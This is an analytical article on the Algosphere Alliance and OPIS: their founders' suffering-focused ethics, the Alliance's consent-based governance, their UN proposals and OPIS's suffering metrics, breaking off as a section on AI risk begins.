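# The Algosphere Alliance: its aims, its workings and its interest in risks from AI

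## What is the Algosphere Alliance, and who is behind it?

The Algosphere Alliance is a coalition of people and organisations who want the world to make alleviating suffering its ethical priority. A small group of people created it in 2011. The name joins the Greek roots for suffering (*algo*) and domain (*sphere*). Its members, whom it calls allies, are volunteers. The Alliance has no internationally recognised legal status and describes itself as simply a place where people exchange ideas and develop projects.

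The Algosphere Alliance wants people in public and private life to give suffering more weight when they make decisions, and this applies to every being able to suffer, human or not. On its homepage it defines suffering as "a feeling of unpleasantness and aversion", but it accepts that other priorities may come first when suffering is "deemed sufficiently light". Without that exception, the definition would cover even a stubbed toe, which few people would rank above education. The Alliance gives no threshold on its homepage and doesn't specify who decides what counts as light, so although untreated cancer pain would clearly be a priority, its position on mild suffering is rather vague.

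Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special or overriding weight to preventing suffering. In a general introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding write that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort, which is close to the Alliance's position. Some people who hold such views worry especially about s-risks (suffering risks), or risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

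### The founders and their ideas

The homepage does not name the members of the 2011 group. *World Governance Approaches to Suffering* (Partners for a Global Management of Suffering, 2024) traces the Alliance's origin to Jean-Christophe Lurenbaum and Robert Daoust. Daoust was one of the Partners, so the attribution is well informed but hardly independent.

Daoust argues that no profession is devoted specifically to relieving suffering. Many doctors, economists, ethicists and lawyers start out wanting to relieve it, he wrote in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. But each profession has its own object (health, wealth, the good, the right), he argued, and none has managed to keep suffering at the front of its concerns. He proposes a field of activity with suffering as its specific object and primary concern. He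 calls this field the algo-sphere in *Let us Deal with Suffering more Effectively*.

The field would have its own science, which Daoust has called both algonomy and algoscience. It would give specialists who now approach suffering from different directions a common framework for sharing information, planning and acting. Daoust also wants them to agree on one new technical term for all unpleasant feelings. He cites pain research as an example of what goes wrong without such a science. He thinks it has not advanced decisively since the 1970s, when he first took an interest in it, and he blames a fundamental problem in pain theory.

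That is a lot to expect of one field, and the comments contain no evidence that a separate discipline would do better than the existing ones working together. Some researchers already measure suffering fairly systematically. The Welfare Footprint Project, which the Algosphere Alliance includes in a working document on measurement, estimates how much time animals spend in physical or psychological pain, and Daoust himself calls its work "amazing". He is probably right on the narrower point that no established discipline covers the whole subject, since the project covers animals and pain clinics cover patients.

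Lurenbaum began with questions about birth and death. In 1985 he wrote a postgraduate thesis in Paris on the regulation of suicide. He self-published the main statement of his views, *Naître est-il dans l'intérêt de l'enfant ?* ("Is being born in the child's interest?") (Lurenbaum, 2011), in the year the Alliance began. He promised 60% of the book's profits to Algosphère, to help create the first global organisation devoted solely to studying and relieving suffering.

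His thesis concerns "root values", which rank above all others and from which secondary values derive. He thinks human history has known only two, the reproduction of life and non-suffering, and that they conflict because being alive exposes anyone to suffering. He uses "ideology of reproduction" for the social discourse that makes reproducing life a norm for everyone, and he holds it responsible for bans on contraception, abortion and assisted suicide, for genital mutilation and for the persecution of homosexuals. He argues that male domination cannot be the whole explanation, because societies have persecuted homosexual men even more than homosexual women, which makes sense if the worry is about heirs.

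Lurenbaum (2010), *Nacer ¿es de interés del niño?*, a summary in Spanish, traces the ideology back 100,000 years to funeral cults, in which the spirits of the dead needed descendants to feed them and give them a way back into life. In his account, Buddhism was the first serious opposition, because its single aim was to extinguish suffering. He dates later events by an "Era of Non-Suffering" that begins with Buddhism, which places Darwin in the era's twenty-fourth century. He credits Darwin with showing that reproduction is not a purpose of nature, and says that feminism, sexual liberation and the study of animal behaviour then weakened the ideology further.

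Lurenbaum considers the objection that many people would put liberty or justice first and would not accept that either is a branch of something else. He asks readers what bothers them about arbitrary imprisonment, or about a law that lets women vote but not men, and evidently expects them to answer "suffering". He says that non-suffering brings liberty and equality with it, whereas the ideology of reproduction has a record of suppressing both.

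This reply does not go far enough. Suppose officials strike a man off the electoral roll, but he never finds out and his life goes no worse. Most people would still say the officials wronged him, even though he didn't suffer. Lurenbaum could answer that such practices eventually lead to suffering. Perhaps they do, but that would only show that liberty is a useful means to non-suffering. A thesis about what human beings have actually put first needs to show that those who fought for liberty valued it only as a means.

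He also discusses Kant's idea of autonomy (reason giving itself its own law), which seems to be a third root value. Lurenbaum answers that Kant's autonomy ultimately serves the ends of nature, including reproduction, and he quotes Kant's condemnations of suicide and of sex for any purpose except procreation. The quotations show that Kant believed sex had a natural purpose, but not that autonomy was a means to it, and Kant is usually read as treating autonomy as the ground of duty. Lurenbaum's argument about happiness is more convincing. He says that people disagree about what happiness is but agree that suffering is what one tries to avoid. That is a decent practical reason to organise around suffering, even for someone who rejects the two-value scheme.

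A more alarming difficulty is that, if birth exposes a child to suffering and a child who is never born misses nothing, the logical course seems to be for humanity to die out. Lurenbaum accepts this inference for a society that thinks only in terms of individual consciousness. He rejects it for what he calls universal consciousness, the standpoint of a person who considers herself to be in the place of every sentient being as far as suffering is concerned. From that standpoint, extinction would not guarantee an end to suffering, because life might emerge again billions of years later and the new creatures might suffer more than if humans had stayed. Daoust argues similarly that lifeless matter produced life once and could do so again, with millions of years of pain before another species could bring suffering under control.

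Both founders are guessing about the very distant future, and Lurenbaum says that nobody can be sure. Neither proposes extinction as the answer. Lurenbaum believes that life has no moral value in itself, but he does not condone killing, because forcing people to die against their will causes great suffering.

He proposes spreading a culture of non-suffering as widely and durably as possible. He thinks such a culture has a handicap, because people attached to reproduction raise children who inherit the attachment. In his words, "nothing reproduces better than reproduction". A culture of non-suffering has to last without urging its followers to have children, so it must pass from person to person. According to the Partners, this is why the Alliance was proposed. The Alliance echoes the idea when it describes its growth as a "self-replicative process", in which existing allies introduce new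 ones. The phrase "ideology of reproduction" also occurs in the Algosphere Alliance's *Alleviation of suffering in the world* (2017), a letter to the United Nations that Jonathan Leighton's organisation, OPIS, also signed. Newcomers only have to share the ethical priority and need not accept any of this theory.

### Culture, knowledge and concrete action

The Algosphere Alliance sets out its programme on its *Vision* page. It observes that the wish to relieve suffering seems to be common everywhere, yet practically no society in thousands of years has made it the ethical priority, and infers that there must be deep-seated reasons for this. It also observes that the many groups already relieving suffering mostly work without strong links to one another. It proposes "to organize the alleviation of suffering, steadily and sustainably", with the Alliance as the cornerstone.

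The Alliance plans to put most of its own effort into culture, which means promoting the value of alleviating suffering until decision-makers everywhere take it into account. It reasons that every ally's work, in whatever field, becomes more effective as that value spreads. In the area of knowledge, it favours a new discipline that would map suffering and provide tools to measure it, so that people can set priorities and check results. This is Daoust's idea almost unchanged. The emphasis on culture is closer to Lurenbaum's thinking, although the page doesn't mention reproduction.

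Concrete action is the most modest of the three areas. The Alliance supports existing public and private organisations, partly by encouraging allies to get involved in them, and it aims to start new activities only for neglected forms of suffering. It also sees attending to one's own suffering as a starting point for relieving the world's.

A principle that the Alliance calls "extended consciousness" unites the cultural part. The Alliance says that, apart from natural empathy, an individual's conscience can look beyond itself and recognise that suffering anywhere "is a part of our own suffering". It illustrates this with Nelson Mandela's remark that the chains on any one of his people were chains on them all. The principle also includes the humbler recognition that each of us suffers, causes suffering and uses suffering for our own ends.

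The Alliance's principle clearly resembles Lurenbaum's universal consciousness, but his version is stronger. He writes that he would be all those future beings who might suffer, and the Partners report that he calls the ego, as the subject of suffering, an illusion. A reader can take the principle as a call to solidarity and set aside the metaphysics, but it is less clear that the principle could then serve the purpose the Alliance gives it. Ordinary empathy already gives a reason to help to a person who cares about strangers while believing that their pain is entirely theirs. By the Alliance's own account, that empathy has never yet been enough to put suffering first.

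### Jonathan Leighton and OPIS

Jonathan Leighton is connected to the Alliance and often mentioned alongside it. He founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a separate think-and-do tank with its own purpose and projects. Its statutes call for the prevention of intense suffering to become "our overriding ethical priority" and treat equal intensities of suffering as mattering equally, whatever the species.

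The two groups have worked together most visibly on measurement. The Algosphere Alliance's working document on measurement lists Leighton, Daoust and Lurenbaum as the managers. It includes Leighton's proposal to map suffering worldwide, and it also links to an OPIS database with separate worksheets for humans and other animals. Daoust has also written of "our efforts concerning quantification" at OPIS.

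None of this makes Leighton a founder of the Alliance. The Partners, who discuss both organisations in the same chapter, credit Lurenbaum and Daoust with founding the Alliance and Leighton with founding OPIS. Leighton may have belonged to the unnamed small group of 2011, but managing a shared document is not evidence of that.

OPIS counts itself as an ally of the Alliance, which is the formal status for a member organisation. The Alliance requires organisations, unlike individuals, to hold the alleviation of suffering as their highest priority, and OPIS's statutes fit this condition. OPIS has no vote, however, because only individual allies take part in decisions.

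### Size, and a separate project

The Alliance is very small. In December 2023, twelve years after its creation, it had 57 people and 9 organisations, according to the Partners. No later count seems to be public, and this one came before the restart that organisers describe in *Algosphere Alliance*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. It counts people who have joined, and because membership carries no dues or duties, it is a poor guide to how many are active.

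Daoust has meanwhile been working on another group, the World Center for the Control of Excessive Suffering. It grew out of About Suffering, a project that ran from February 2023 to November 2024 and whose book the Partners edited. The Center's *Administration Notebook*, last updated in August 2025, describes an unincorporated group with five associates and a reserve of $1,800. The Alliance is not among the associates, and Daoust is the only one labelled "worker". He co-founded the Center with Manu Herrán, who had helped translate Lurenbaum's summary into Spanish.

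The Alliance is very small for what it plans to do. The *Call for collaboration* on the Effective Altruism Forum is an appeal for a team to build the World Center, the new science and an AI application that would answer questions about suffering. As of August 2025, the Center had suspended its work until such a team existed.

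## How does the Alliance take decisions?

The Algosphere Alliance describes itself as a global direct democracy with no president, board of directors or head office. Individual allies all have equal power over decisions. They decide by consent, meaning that a proposal passes when no objection remains, and they vote only when discussion fails.

### Joining

The Alliance treats everyone in the world as an "invitee", who may make proposals and join discussions but may not take part in decisions. Under its *Operating rules*, an invitee can become an ally only if an existing ally vouches for them. After an informal conversation or two, the existing ally emails the Alliance, copying the newcomer, to testify that the newcomer wants to join and considers alleviating suffering in the world an ethical priority. The Alliance finds a contact for anyone who doesn't already know an ally.

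To join, an organisation must put the alleviation of suffering first, but an individual need not. A doctor who cares equally about honesty and relieving pain could therefore join, while a hospital that puts public health first could not. The Alliance gives no reason for denying organisations a vote, but one effect is that nobody gets a say both in person and through an organisation.

Other allies cannot turn a newcomer down. This keeps joining easy and friendly, but because the operating rules contain no waiting period, an ally who expected to lose a vote could vouch for a dozen friends the week before. In a group of 57, a dozen new votes could easily change the result, although nobody has much reason to try with so little money or power at stake.

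### From proposal to decision

An ally, an invitee or a center of interest (a self-organised group of allies working on one theme) can make a proposal. According to the Alliance's description of the process, the webmaster circulates the proposal, has it translated into the languages allies use and organises a period for objections. The allies consider the proposal in the Agora, the space for proposals and objections.

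The Algosphere Alliance takes decisions by consent, which it defines as no one saying no. Consent is easier to reach than consensus, which the Alliance defines as everyone saying yes, because an ally who is lukewarm about a proposal or never reads it doesn't hold it up. If someone objects, the allies discuss the objection until the objector withdraws it, perhaps because the proposer has amended the text, or until everyone agrees with it. In the second case, the proposer has to change the proposal or abandon it.

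The Algosphere Alliance's *Meeting skype 24 novembre 2013* (2013), a set of minutes in French, gives an example. This was a working meeting of four people, not a decision by all the allies in the Agora. Lurenbaum proposed a center of interest on making living languages non-sexist. One participant worried that feminists had more urgent problems and that the Alliance would look ridiculous. Daoust replied that they were only opening a space for interested people to join over time. The participant agreed to open the center but insisted that somebody had to be able to carry the project. The minutes record the decision as "pas d'objection" (no objection). If the group had needed consensus, it would have had to persuade her that the project was a good idea.

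Ten proposals passed this way at a meeting scheduled for one hour. All ten came from Lurenbaum or Daoust, in one case jointly with another ally. In a group this small, the people who write the proposals largely determine which questions the allies decide, even if all allies have an equal say in the decisions.

If discussion doesn't remove an objection, an ally who considers it contrary to the Alliance's interest can demand a vote. An ordinary proposal needs a simple majority of the participants, and a constitutional one needs two thirds.

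There is a separate procedure for objections that an ally thinks should not count at all. Any ally can contest an objection's admissibility through the Agora. The Alliance then picks five allies at random, who have 15 days to give a ruling and must work in the open. An objection is inadmissible if it:

- gives priority to an ethic other than the Alliance's;
- rests on an understanding or belief that democratic institutions responsible for assessing information have not generally validated; or
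- rests on an illogical argument.

The Alliance uses "democratic institutions" broadly to mean bodies that the general public trusts. A private establishment can qualify if the public can audit it.

### A worked example: an official position on AI

Suppose some allies propose an official position calling for a ban on AI systems that might be able to suffer. One ally objects that the ban would delay medical tools that relieve pain. This ally accepts the Alliance's priority, so the objection is clearly admissible. The proposers then limit the ban to systems that developers design to have feelings, and the ally withdraws the objection.

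A second ally objects that companies should be free to build whatever they like. This objection puts liberty ahead of relieving suffering, so if anyone contested it, the five arbitrators would have to reject it.

Suppose someone objects that the ban is pointless because machines cannot suffer. No institution has established whether machines can suffer, so the arbitrators might well reject this objection as an unvalidated belief. The Alliance applies this test only to objections, so a proposal that rests on a speculative belief could pass while an equally speculative objection to it is inadmissible. This looks like a flaw in the rules, and it matters most on subjects like AI, where the central facts are in dispute. The objector could avoid this problem by arguing that nobody knows whether machines can suffer, which is much easier to support.

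Finally, an ally objects that the Alliance knows too little about AI to take a position, and refuses to withdraw the objection. Another ally thinks silence would harm the Alliance and demands a vote. If all 57 allies vote yes or no, the official position needs a simple majority, which is 29 votes. A constitutional decision, such as writing the ban into the Alliance's Constitution, would need two thirds, which is 38.

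The Alliance refers to a majority "of the participants", but doesn't state how abstentions count in either its operating rules or its description of the vote. Suppose 27 allies vote yes, 20 vote no and 10 abstain. If the abstainers count as participants, the proposal is two votes short of the 29 it needs and fails. If they don't, it needs only 24 of the remaining 47 votes and passes. A constitutional change would need 38 votes if the abstainers count and 32 if they don't. A separate user's guide to the Agora may explain how abstentions count.

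The same texts set no minimum turnout, so three allies could apparently settle a matter by two votes to one. A similar procedure with stricter rules is used by the At-Large Advisory Committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its members can approve a motion by letting seven days pass without a formal objection. If someone objects, the committee votes, and approval requires at least five non-abstaining votes, with more in favour than against. A similar deadline for objections and a minimum number of votes would remove most of the uncertainty in the Alliance's rules.

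### How much protection does an objector have?

Consent lets a single person stop any proposal, which is usually seen as protecting minorities but also as risking paralysis. The Alliance's fallback vote prevents paralysis, but it also removes much of the protection. Any ally can demand the vote, including the one whose proposal is stuck, and need only believe that the objection is contrary to the Alliance's interest. A minority of 28 out of 57 could then lose. An objector therefore has no veto, but does have a valuable right to a proper discussion before the majority decides.

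The Alliance's rule against objections based on another ethic has a parallel in sociocracy, a method of running organisations by consent. Groups that use sociocracy generally accept an objection only if the objector gives reasons to think that the proposal would harm the group's aim, so personal preference is not enough. This limit is sensible because a series of objections could otherwise turn a group that exists to relieve suffering into one with a different aim.

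This bar on objections is a greater drawback for the Alliance than it would be for most groups, however. A housing cooperative can ignore objections unrelated to housing without taking a position on ethics. But the Alliance's aim is itself an ethical ranking, so when it excludes objections based on other ethics, it excludes criticism of the aim. If the Alliance wanted to endorse lying to dying patients whenever the truth would distress them, an ally could not object that patients have a right to the truth. The ally would have to argue that lies cause more suffering in the end. Yet this ally may have joined honestly, because joining requires only that alleviating suffering be one ethical priority among others.

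The bar applies only to objections, so the same ally could vote no for any reason. But a vote takes place only if an objection remains after discussion. Read literally, the rules would let the proposal about dying patients pass without a vote even if most allies opposed it, provided that their only grounds were patients' rights and the arbitrators applied the criteria strictly.

The arbitrators come from the same membership and might be lenient. With only five of them, much would depend on who was drawn. If 19 of the 57 allies sympathised with the objector, sympathisers would form a majority of a randomly chosen panel about one time in five.

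At least one participant found the Alliance closed to criticism. In a September 2017 email, this person complained that challenges from outside were not on the agenda and that staying among like-minded people prevented objectivity. This is one person's experience, and it concerns the group's culture more than its formal rules. To its credit, the Alliance included the email in a working document on its identity, which outsiders can read.

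Lurenbaum's notes in the same document help to explain why slow decisions might not bother the Alliance much. He favours progress by tiny, slow, almost irreversible steps, each building on the last, and on that timescale a few months of argument over a proposal matters little. Irreversibility is harder to defend, because mistakes are likely to last about as long as successes. An ally who wants to undo a decision has to make a new proposal, which faces objections like any other.

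### Centers of interest

Most activity needs no decision by the Alliance. Allies can propose a new center of interest or take part in an existing one, and participants may share information, hold discussions and develop projects as they like. If they need approval to move forward, they can ask a parent center or the Alliance as a whole. They must ask the whole Alliance if they want it to make a public statement. A center's goals have no official backing until the allies accept a specific proposal.

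The Algosphere Alliance's working page on technology shows why this separation is useful. Anyone may sign up or leave, the managers are Daoust and another ally, Victor Massé, and the page ends with a space for proposals to the Alliance. It links to OpenAI and Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, but also to material on "free energy" and engines that supposedly run on water. If the Alliance were responsible for everything its centers collected, it would have to defend this material or control what they list. But its name is at the top of the page, so a casual visitor could easily mistake the contents for its views.

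### Who speaks for the Alliance, and who pays?

The Alliance's website is its only official channel for speaking in public. Changes to the site have to go through the Agora, which makes sense for a group without leaders, because allies can then object before the Alliance says anything in public. The 2017 letter to the United Nations is on the site as an official position, but articles in the newsletter, AlgoNews, do not necessarily reflect the Alliance's views. Allies can speak for themselves. The Alliance can also mandate someone to speak for it on a specific matter, and it publishes these mandates.

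Participants in the 2013 meeting took this restriction seriously. Lurenbaum had proposed that an ally speak for the Alliance at a secularist platform's event in Brussels. Another participant was uneasy about the draft, including its treatment of Darwinism, and described himself as consenting but not "informed". Lurenbaum then said it was too early to approve the draft. The group decided that the ally could speak only in a personal capacity.

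Smaller matters go to the Communication Committee, also known as the Communication Council, which runs the website. At least two members must handle any proposal they judge minor. They can also decide how to present information the Alliance has already approved, though the allies can demand changes afterwards. The committee did a fair amount of the routine work and listed eleven meetings for 2019 (Communication Council, 2019).

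It is not always obvious whether a decision is minor or major. In *LinkedIn Algosphere*, Massé (2021) told the Council about a new LinkedIn page for the Alliance, created simply so that a personal profile could link to it. Three days later Lurenbaum objected to the French description, which called the network "humanitarian". He said the word suggested emergency aid and was too close to humanism, a particularly controversial ethic. Within about two hours he, Daoust and Massé had changed the page, and they invited further suggestions. This was a reasonable way to fix a LinkedIn page, but it meant that three people settled how the Alliance would describe its mission to the public, after the page already existed.

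The Alliance has no internationally recognised legal status, so when a project needs a legal structure or has to handle funds, its organisers can create an entity in the relevant country. If they want a close connection to the Alliance, they should include allies in the management. The Algosphere Agency is one such entity. It pays for the services associated with the website, finances the Alliance's information systems and is legally responsible for the site.

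The Agency's existing directors choose new ones; the allies do not elect them. The Agency also manages the access codes to the information systems under a mandate from the Alliance, and the Communication Council only advises on who gets them. The allies could presumably withdraw the mandate, but they would then need the directors to hand over the codes.

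## What have the Alliance and OPIS proposed?

The Alliance made its most ambitious public proposals in an open letter to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in September 2017, with copies to the heads of five UN bodies, including those for refugees, children and health. OPIS and the ReCivitas Institute, a Brazilian group that campaigns for a basic income, also signed the letter. The signatories asked for a global universal income, a single command for all the world's armed forces and a Universal Declaration of the Rights of Sentient Beings. No reply from the UN seems to be public.

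The proposals depend on one another. The signatories expect a shared income to build trust between peoples, and they think countries that trust one another could give up control of their armies. They also think this trust requires a common ethical priority, which the declaration would supply.

### A global universal income

The signatories define a universal income as an unconditional right to resources, which the community gives every individual from birth to death. It could consist partly of money and partly of goods and services, such as housing or health care, and people less able to look after themselves, such as babies, could receive more. The signatories point out that, by this definition, many countries with universal health care or education already have a form of universal income. Most people use the term more narrowly, for a regular cash payment to everyone.

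The signatories also suggest reserving part of the income for plant-based food, which would reduce the suffering of farmed animals. This may be a good idea, but that part of the income would not be unconditional, and it would give poor families less of the freedom and autonomy that the signatories list among the benefits.

They propose a world fund, similar to the sovereign wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, that would keep its capital and use the dividends to help pay for the income. In its first year, the fund would take 1% of the capital that people leave at death. The share would rise by one percentage point a year and reach 100% after about a century. From an estate of $200,000, the fund would take $2,000 in year 1 and $60,000 in year 30.

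The signatories do not estimate how much income this would provide. Suppose, for illustration, that people leave $10 trillion every year, the fund earns 4% and pays it all out, and the population stays at 8 billion.

| Year | Share of estates taken | Capital in the fund | Yearly income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $0.1 trillion | $0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | $5.5 trillion | $27.50 |
| 30 | 30% | $46.5 trillion | $232.50 |
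| 50 | 50% | $127.5 trillion | $637.50 |

The later figures are probably too high, because people who inherit less will also leave less. Even on these figures, a child born in year 1 would be about 30 before the fund paid her $20 a month. The slow start makes the scheme easier to accept, since heirs lose very little at first, but it also means the scheme does almost nothing for people who are poor now.

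One objection is that people would avoid the levy. The signatories themselves ask whether people would make sure to have no capital left when they die. They wonder how to move from an economy of stocks, such as houses and investments, to one in which people convert their capital into an income for life. But that would make avoidance worse, because a widower who sells his house in return for a lifelong pension leaves nothing for the fund to take. The buyer may be a company, whose property never passes through an estate. Parents could also give their money away early or hide it abroad, which the signatories don't discuss. The fund would need rules on gifts and companies as well as estates, and nearly every country would have to enforce them.

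The signatories also argue that inheritance is really a public expenditure, because without the institutions that carry out wills, a dead person's capital would stay with the state. But courts also enforce employment contracts, and that doesn't make every salary a public expenditure. The signatories say they are not questioning private property, so they need some reason to treat the wishes of the dead differently. One possible reason is that the dead can't suffer, although the living may suffer from knowing that their children will get nothing.

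The signatories trace inheritance to what Lurenbaum calls the "ideology of reproduction". Their argument is stronger when they cite the economist Thomas Piketty on inequality and say that inheritance concentrates wealth and political power in fewer and fewer hands. That is a good argument for a steep inheritance tax, but not necessarily for one of 100%.

The signatories suggest starting with refugees. The UN refugee agency has given cash assistance in around 60 countries since the 1980s, and they see this as an early form of a global income. They would extend it next to other vulnerable groups, with high priority for abandoned children, and eventually to everyone. This is the most practical part of the letter. The agency's work shows that an international body can identify people in need across many countries and get money to them, but refugees are a small part of humanity, so it doesn't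 show that anyone could finance an income for the whole world.

### One command for all armed forces

The signatories observe that, over the centuries, command of armed forces has passed to larger and larger groups, from clans and villages to nations and regional alliances. Each step, whether voluntary or forced, replaced local conflicts with peace. They think a final step, to a single command for the whole planet, would remove the risk of war between nations.

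It might, but it would not remove the risk of civil war, which often breaks out in countries that officially have one army. The more serious danger is tyranny, since it is hard to see who could take power back if the world's only army seized it. The signatories ask how to keep a single command from threatening democracy when no other country's forces could counterbalance it, but they offer no answer. They borrow the term "perpetual peace" from Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay, but Kant preferred a federation of separate states because he feared that a single power over all of them would become a despotism.

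The signatories say that annual military spending of $1,700 billion equals a universal income of $230 per person a year. They take the spending figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) data for 2015. The division is correct for the world population at the time, which was about 7.4 billion. SIPRI's estimate for 2024 was $2,718 billion, or about $330 for each of about 8.2 billion people. That is 90 cents a day, although part of the increase is inflation.

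These amounts are the most that disarmament could provide, because they assume military spending falls to zero. A world command would still need soldiers and equipment, and the signatories expect budgets to shrink, not disappear. If spending fell by half, the 2024 figure would be about $165 per person.

The signatories believe that countries would hand over their armies only if all groups of humans trusted one another, and they take such trust to mean agreeing on "a unique ethical priority". They ask what goal could achieve greater consensus than the alleviation of suffering. In doing so, they assume the agreement that their plan needs. Nearly everyone thinks suffering is bad, but a devout believer may put obedience to God first, and the Alliance admits that hardly any society has ever put relieving suffering first.

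However, full ethical agreement may not be necessary. NATO's members place troops under a joint command without agreeing on one supreme value, because they face common threats. This example supports the signatories' case a little, but a world army would have no outside enemy to unite its members.

### A declaration for all sentient beings

The proposed declaration would update the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to cover non-human animals and make the alleviation of suffering the foundation of international law. The Alliance also has a separate official position on fundamental rights. According to the Partners' summary in *World Governance Approaches to Suffering*, the Alliance wants these rights to take suffering explicitly into account, so that relieving it becomes the international community's ethical priority.

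The signatories recommend a project group from several disciplines and do not offer a draft declaration themselves. The group would also link the new priority to happiness, liberty, solidarity and equality. The signatories do not say what should happen when these conflict, which a declaration that puts suffering first needs to settle. For example, it would have to settle whether freedom of expression should give way if a government could spare its citizens great distress by suppressing news of a massacre.

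Their objections to the 1948 text are more specific. They find "dignity" ambiguous, and they describe the right to marriage as a patriarchal invention that discriminates against single people. They argue that if marriage brings legal advantages, it is unfair to those who don't marry, and if it brings none, the right is meaningless. But the 1948 article also forbids forced marriage and restrictions on adults marrying because of race, nationality or religion. Those protections prevent a good deal of suffering and would matter even if marriage brought no legal advantages.

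### AlgoNews and the document on measurement

The Alliance also tried to spread its priority through AlgoNews, its collaborative newsletter. In *AlgoNews*, the editorial committee's working document, a member describes the newsletter as a detailed press review of the past quarter's events. It had sections on the world and on the Alliance's network, and its editors sometimes added comments. A draft of the covering email features groups and campaigns including OPIS, L214 (a French animal-rights group), a campaign for Julian Assange and one against circumcision.

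The committee postponed a commentary on assisted suicide so that it could publish one view in favour and one against, and it hoped to start an online debate among readers. It also worried about whether people were reading the newsletter, and one member suggested opening with a short summary for people who would read no further.

The committee kept archives for 2018 to 2020. The last traceable issue of AlgoNews is number 29, for spring 2021, which is known from a discussion of whether its title should have brackets. AlgoNews may have continued after that.

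In its working document on measurement, the Alliance sets itself the bigger aim of measuring and mapping suffering throughout the world. One idea in the document was a web page with a permanent, continually updated account of the world's suffering, including its causes and what relieves it. Another contributor wanted a map and dashboard on the Alliance's homepage to guide its work. The map would separate human suffering, suffering that people cause to animals, and the suffering of wild animals, which the contributor thought might be the largest category. In 2016 Daoust suggested promoting an observatory to quantify suffering.

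Lurenbaum made a smaller, more practical proposal to work with Yuka, a French app that scans food and cosmetics and rates their effects on health. He recalled that one of Algosphère's early projects was to give consumers an indicator of the suffering behind a product. Even a rough indicator would be useful, because shoppers only need to compare one box of eggs with another, whereas a world map needs figures for everything. The document ends with an empty section for proposals to the Alliance.

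### OPIS's suffering metrics

OPIS has taken measurement further. Leighton sets out its approach in *The Tango of Ethics* (2023), where he criticises the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a standard measure of the harm that diseases do. A DALY total is the sum of the years people lose by dying early and the years they live with a disability, with each year of disability multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). In *What we measure and why*, IHME, the research institute behind the Global Burden of Disease study, gives the example of a man who dies in an accident at 20 and so loses 62.6 years to early death.

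Leighton objects that neither part measures suffering directly. Anencephaly, in which a baby is born without part of the brain, is completely disabling but apparently causes no suffering. A condition that causes agony may get a low weight if the patient functions well most of the time. He also objects that the weights come from asking healthy people to compare conditions they don't have.

He proposes two additional metrics, which use ratings of suffering from 0 to 10:

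- Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS) counts time at about 7 or above.
- Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES) counts time at about 9 or above, in days so that short episodes remain visible.

An invented example shows the difference. A thousand people have condition A, which makes their joints stiff all year. Condition A has a disability weight of 0.3, and their suffering stays at about 4. Another thousand have condition B, which causes attacks of terrible pain but leaves them well in between, so its weight averages only 0.05. Each person with B spends 240 hours a year at 9 or 10 and another 240 at 7 or 8. Neither condition kills anyone.

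| Metric | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs | 300 | 50 |
| YLSS | 0 | 55 |
| DLES | 0 | 10,000 |

A health ministry that looked only at DALYs would consider A six times as bad as B. If it used either of OPIS's metrics, it would put B first.

A disease that killed people painlessly would score zero on both new metrics, which is a good reason to use them alongside existing measures, as Leighton recommends. The cut-offs are also crude. A drug that reduced everyone's pain from 10 to 9 would not change the DLES total, while one that reduced it from 9 to 8 would bring the total to zero.

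A reader of OPIS's report on its pilot survey, *How to quantify global human suffering*, objected to putting numbers on things that have no meaningful numerical interpretation. Leighton largely agreed, replying that the numbers can stand for categories, but that problems arise when people treat them as points on a linear scale or add them up. Separate categories for severe and extreme suffering are meant to avoid this. In other comments, Leighton says that reducing suffering from a true 10 to an 8 probably matters far more than reducing it from 3 to 1.

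This is a good reply on intensity, but OPIS still adds up suffering across time and people. One day of extreme suffering for each of 10,000 people gives the same DLES total as 27 years of it for one person, and many people would think the second case worse.

Another problem is that one person's 10 may be another's 7. OPIS suggests defining 10 as "literally unbearable", the point at which suffering overrides the will to live. It could also adjust the ratings by asking people to compare several conditions they have had. Patients with cluster headaches, which cause extreme pain around one eye, have rated them well above childbirth and kidney stones.

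The pilot survey ran from September 2024 to March 2025 and received 485 responses. OPIS had hoped for 5,000 to 10,000, according to *Participants Sought for Wide-Ranging Survey on Global Suffering*, a notice from the international hospice association IAHPC. The results do not represent typical patients, because OPIS recruited some respondents through patient groups and people gave details only about the conditions that had caused some of their worst suffering.

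The figures also show how unreliable memory can be. The 45 people who gave usable answers about cluster headaches reported an average of 112 days of extreme suffering a year. Alfredo Parra had earlier estimated about one day, based on the pain of the attacks alone. OPIS calculated about 17 days for a simplified case in which untreated patients have three hours of severe attacks a day, some for three months of the year and others all year. It concluded that respondents had probably overstated the time several times over, partly because they rated long periods at the level of their worst moments. The figure for tinnitus was slightly higher than for cluster headaches, at 119 days, but it came from only 13 people. Ministries should not use these figures to set priorities, and OPIS does not suggest that they should.

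The survey gives better support for measuring suffering separately from life satisfaction. People who currently had cluster headaches rated their lives at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8 for all respondents. A government that tracked only life satisfaction could easily overlook them. OPIS wants to run a larger survey with a more diverse sample and questions about shorter periods, such as the past day or week.

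### Compassionate governance

In June 2025 OPIS published *Compassionate Governance*, a guide for people who advocate or implement policy. According to the announcement (OPIS, 2025), the guide combines ethics, game theory, conflict resolution and democratic reform, and includes a section on AI and a long list of policies to prevent human, animal and possibly machine suffering. It recommends citizens' assemblies, more open-source government and a move away from first-past-the-post elections. Speakers from campaigns on AI, plant-based food and Israeli-Palestinian peace were due to join the launch webinar.

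These reforms are much easier to try than a world army, since one country or even one city can start alone. But they are less directly tied to reducing suffering. A citizens' assembly may hear better evidence than a parliament and still put lower taxes ahead of pain relief or farmed animals, so OPIS would have to persuade the assembly's members as well as change how decisions are made.

In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton (2026) argues to policymakers that preventing suffering should be central to government. The paper's concerns range from dying patients who cannot get morphine to autonomous weapons.

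## What have they said about suffering caused by AI?

The Algosphere Alliance has said very little about suffering caused by AI. It has a center of interest on AI and now counts AI among the risks its network works on, but no official position, paper or project on the subject seems to be public. Leighton and OPIS have said much more, and their main worry is that powerful AI could make society's current neglect of suffering permanent.

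### The Alliance's record

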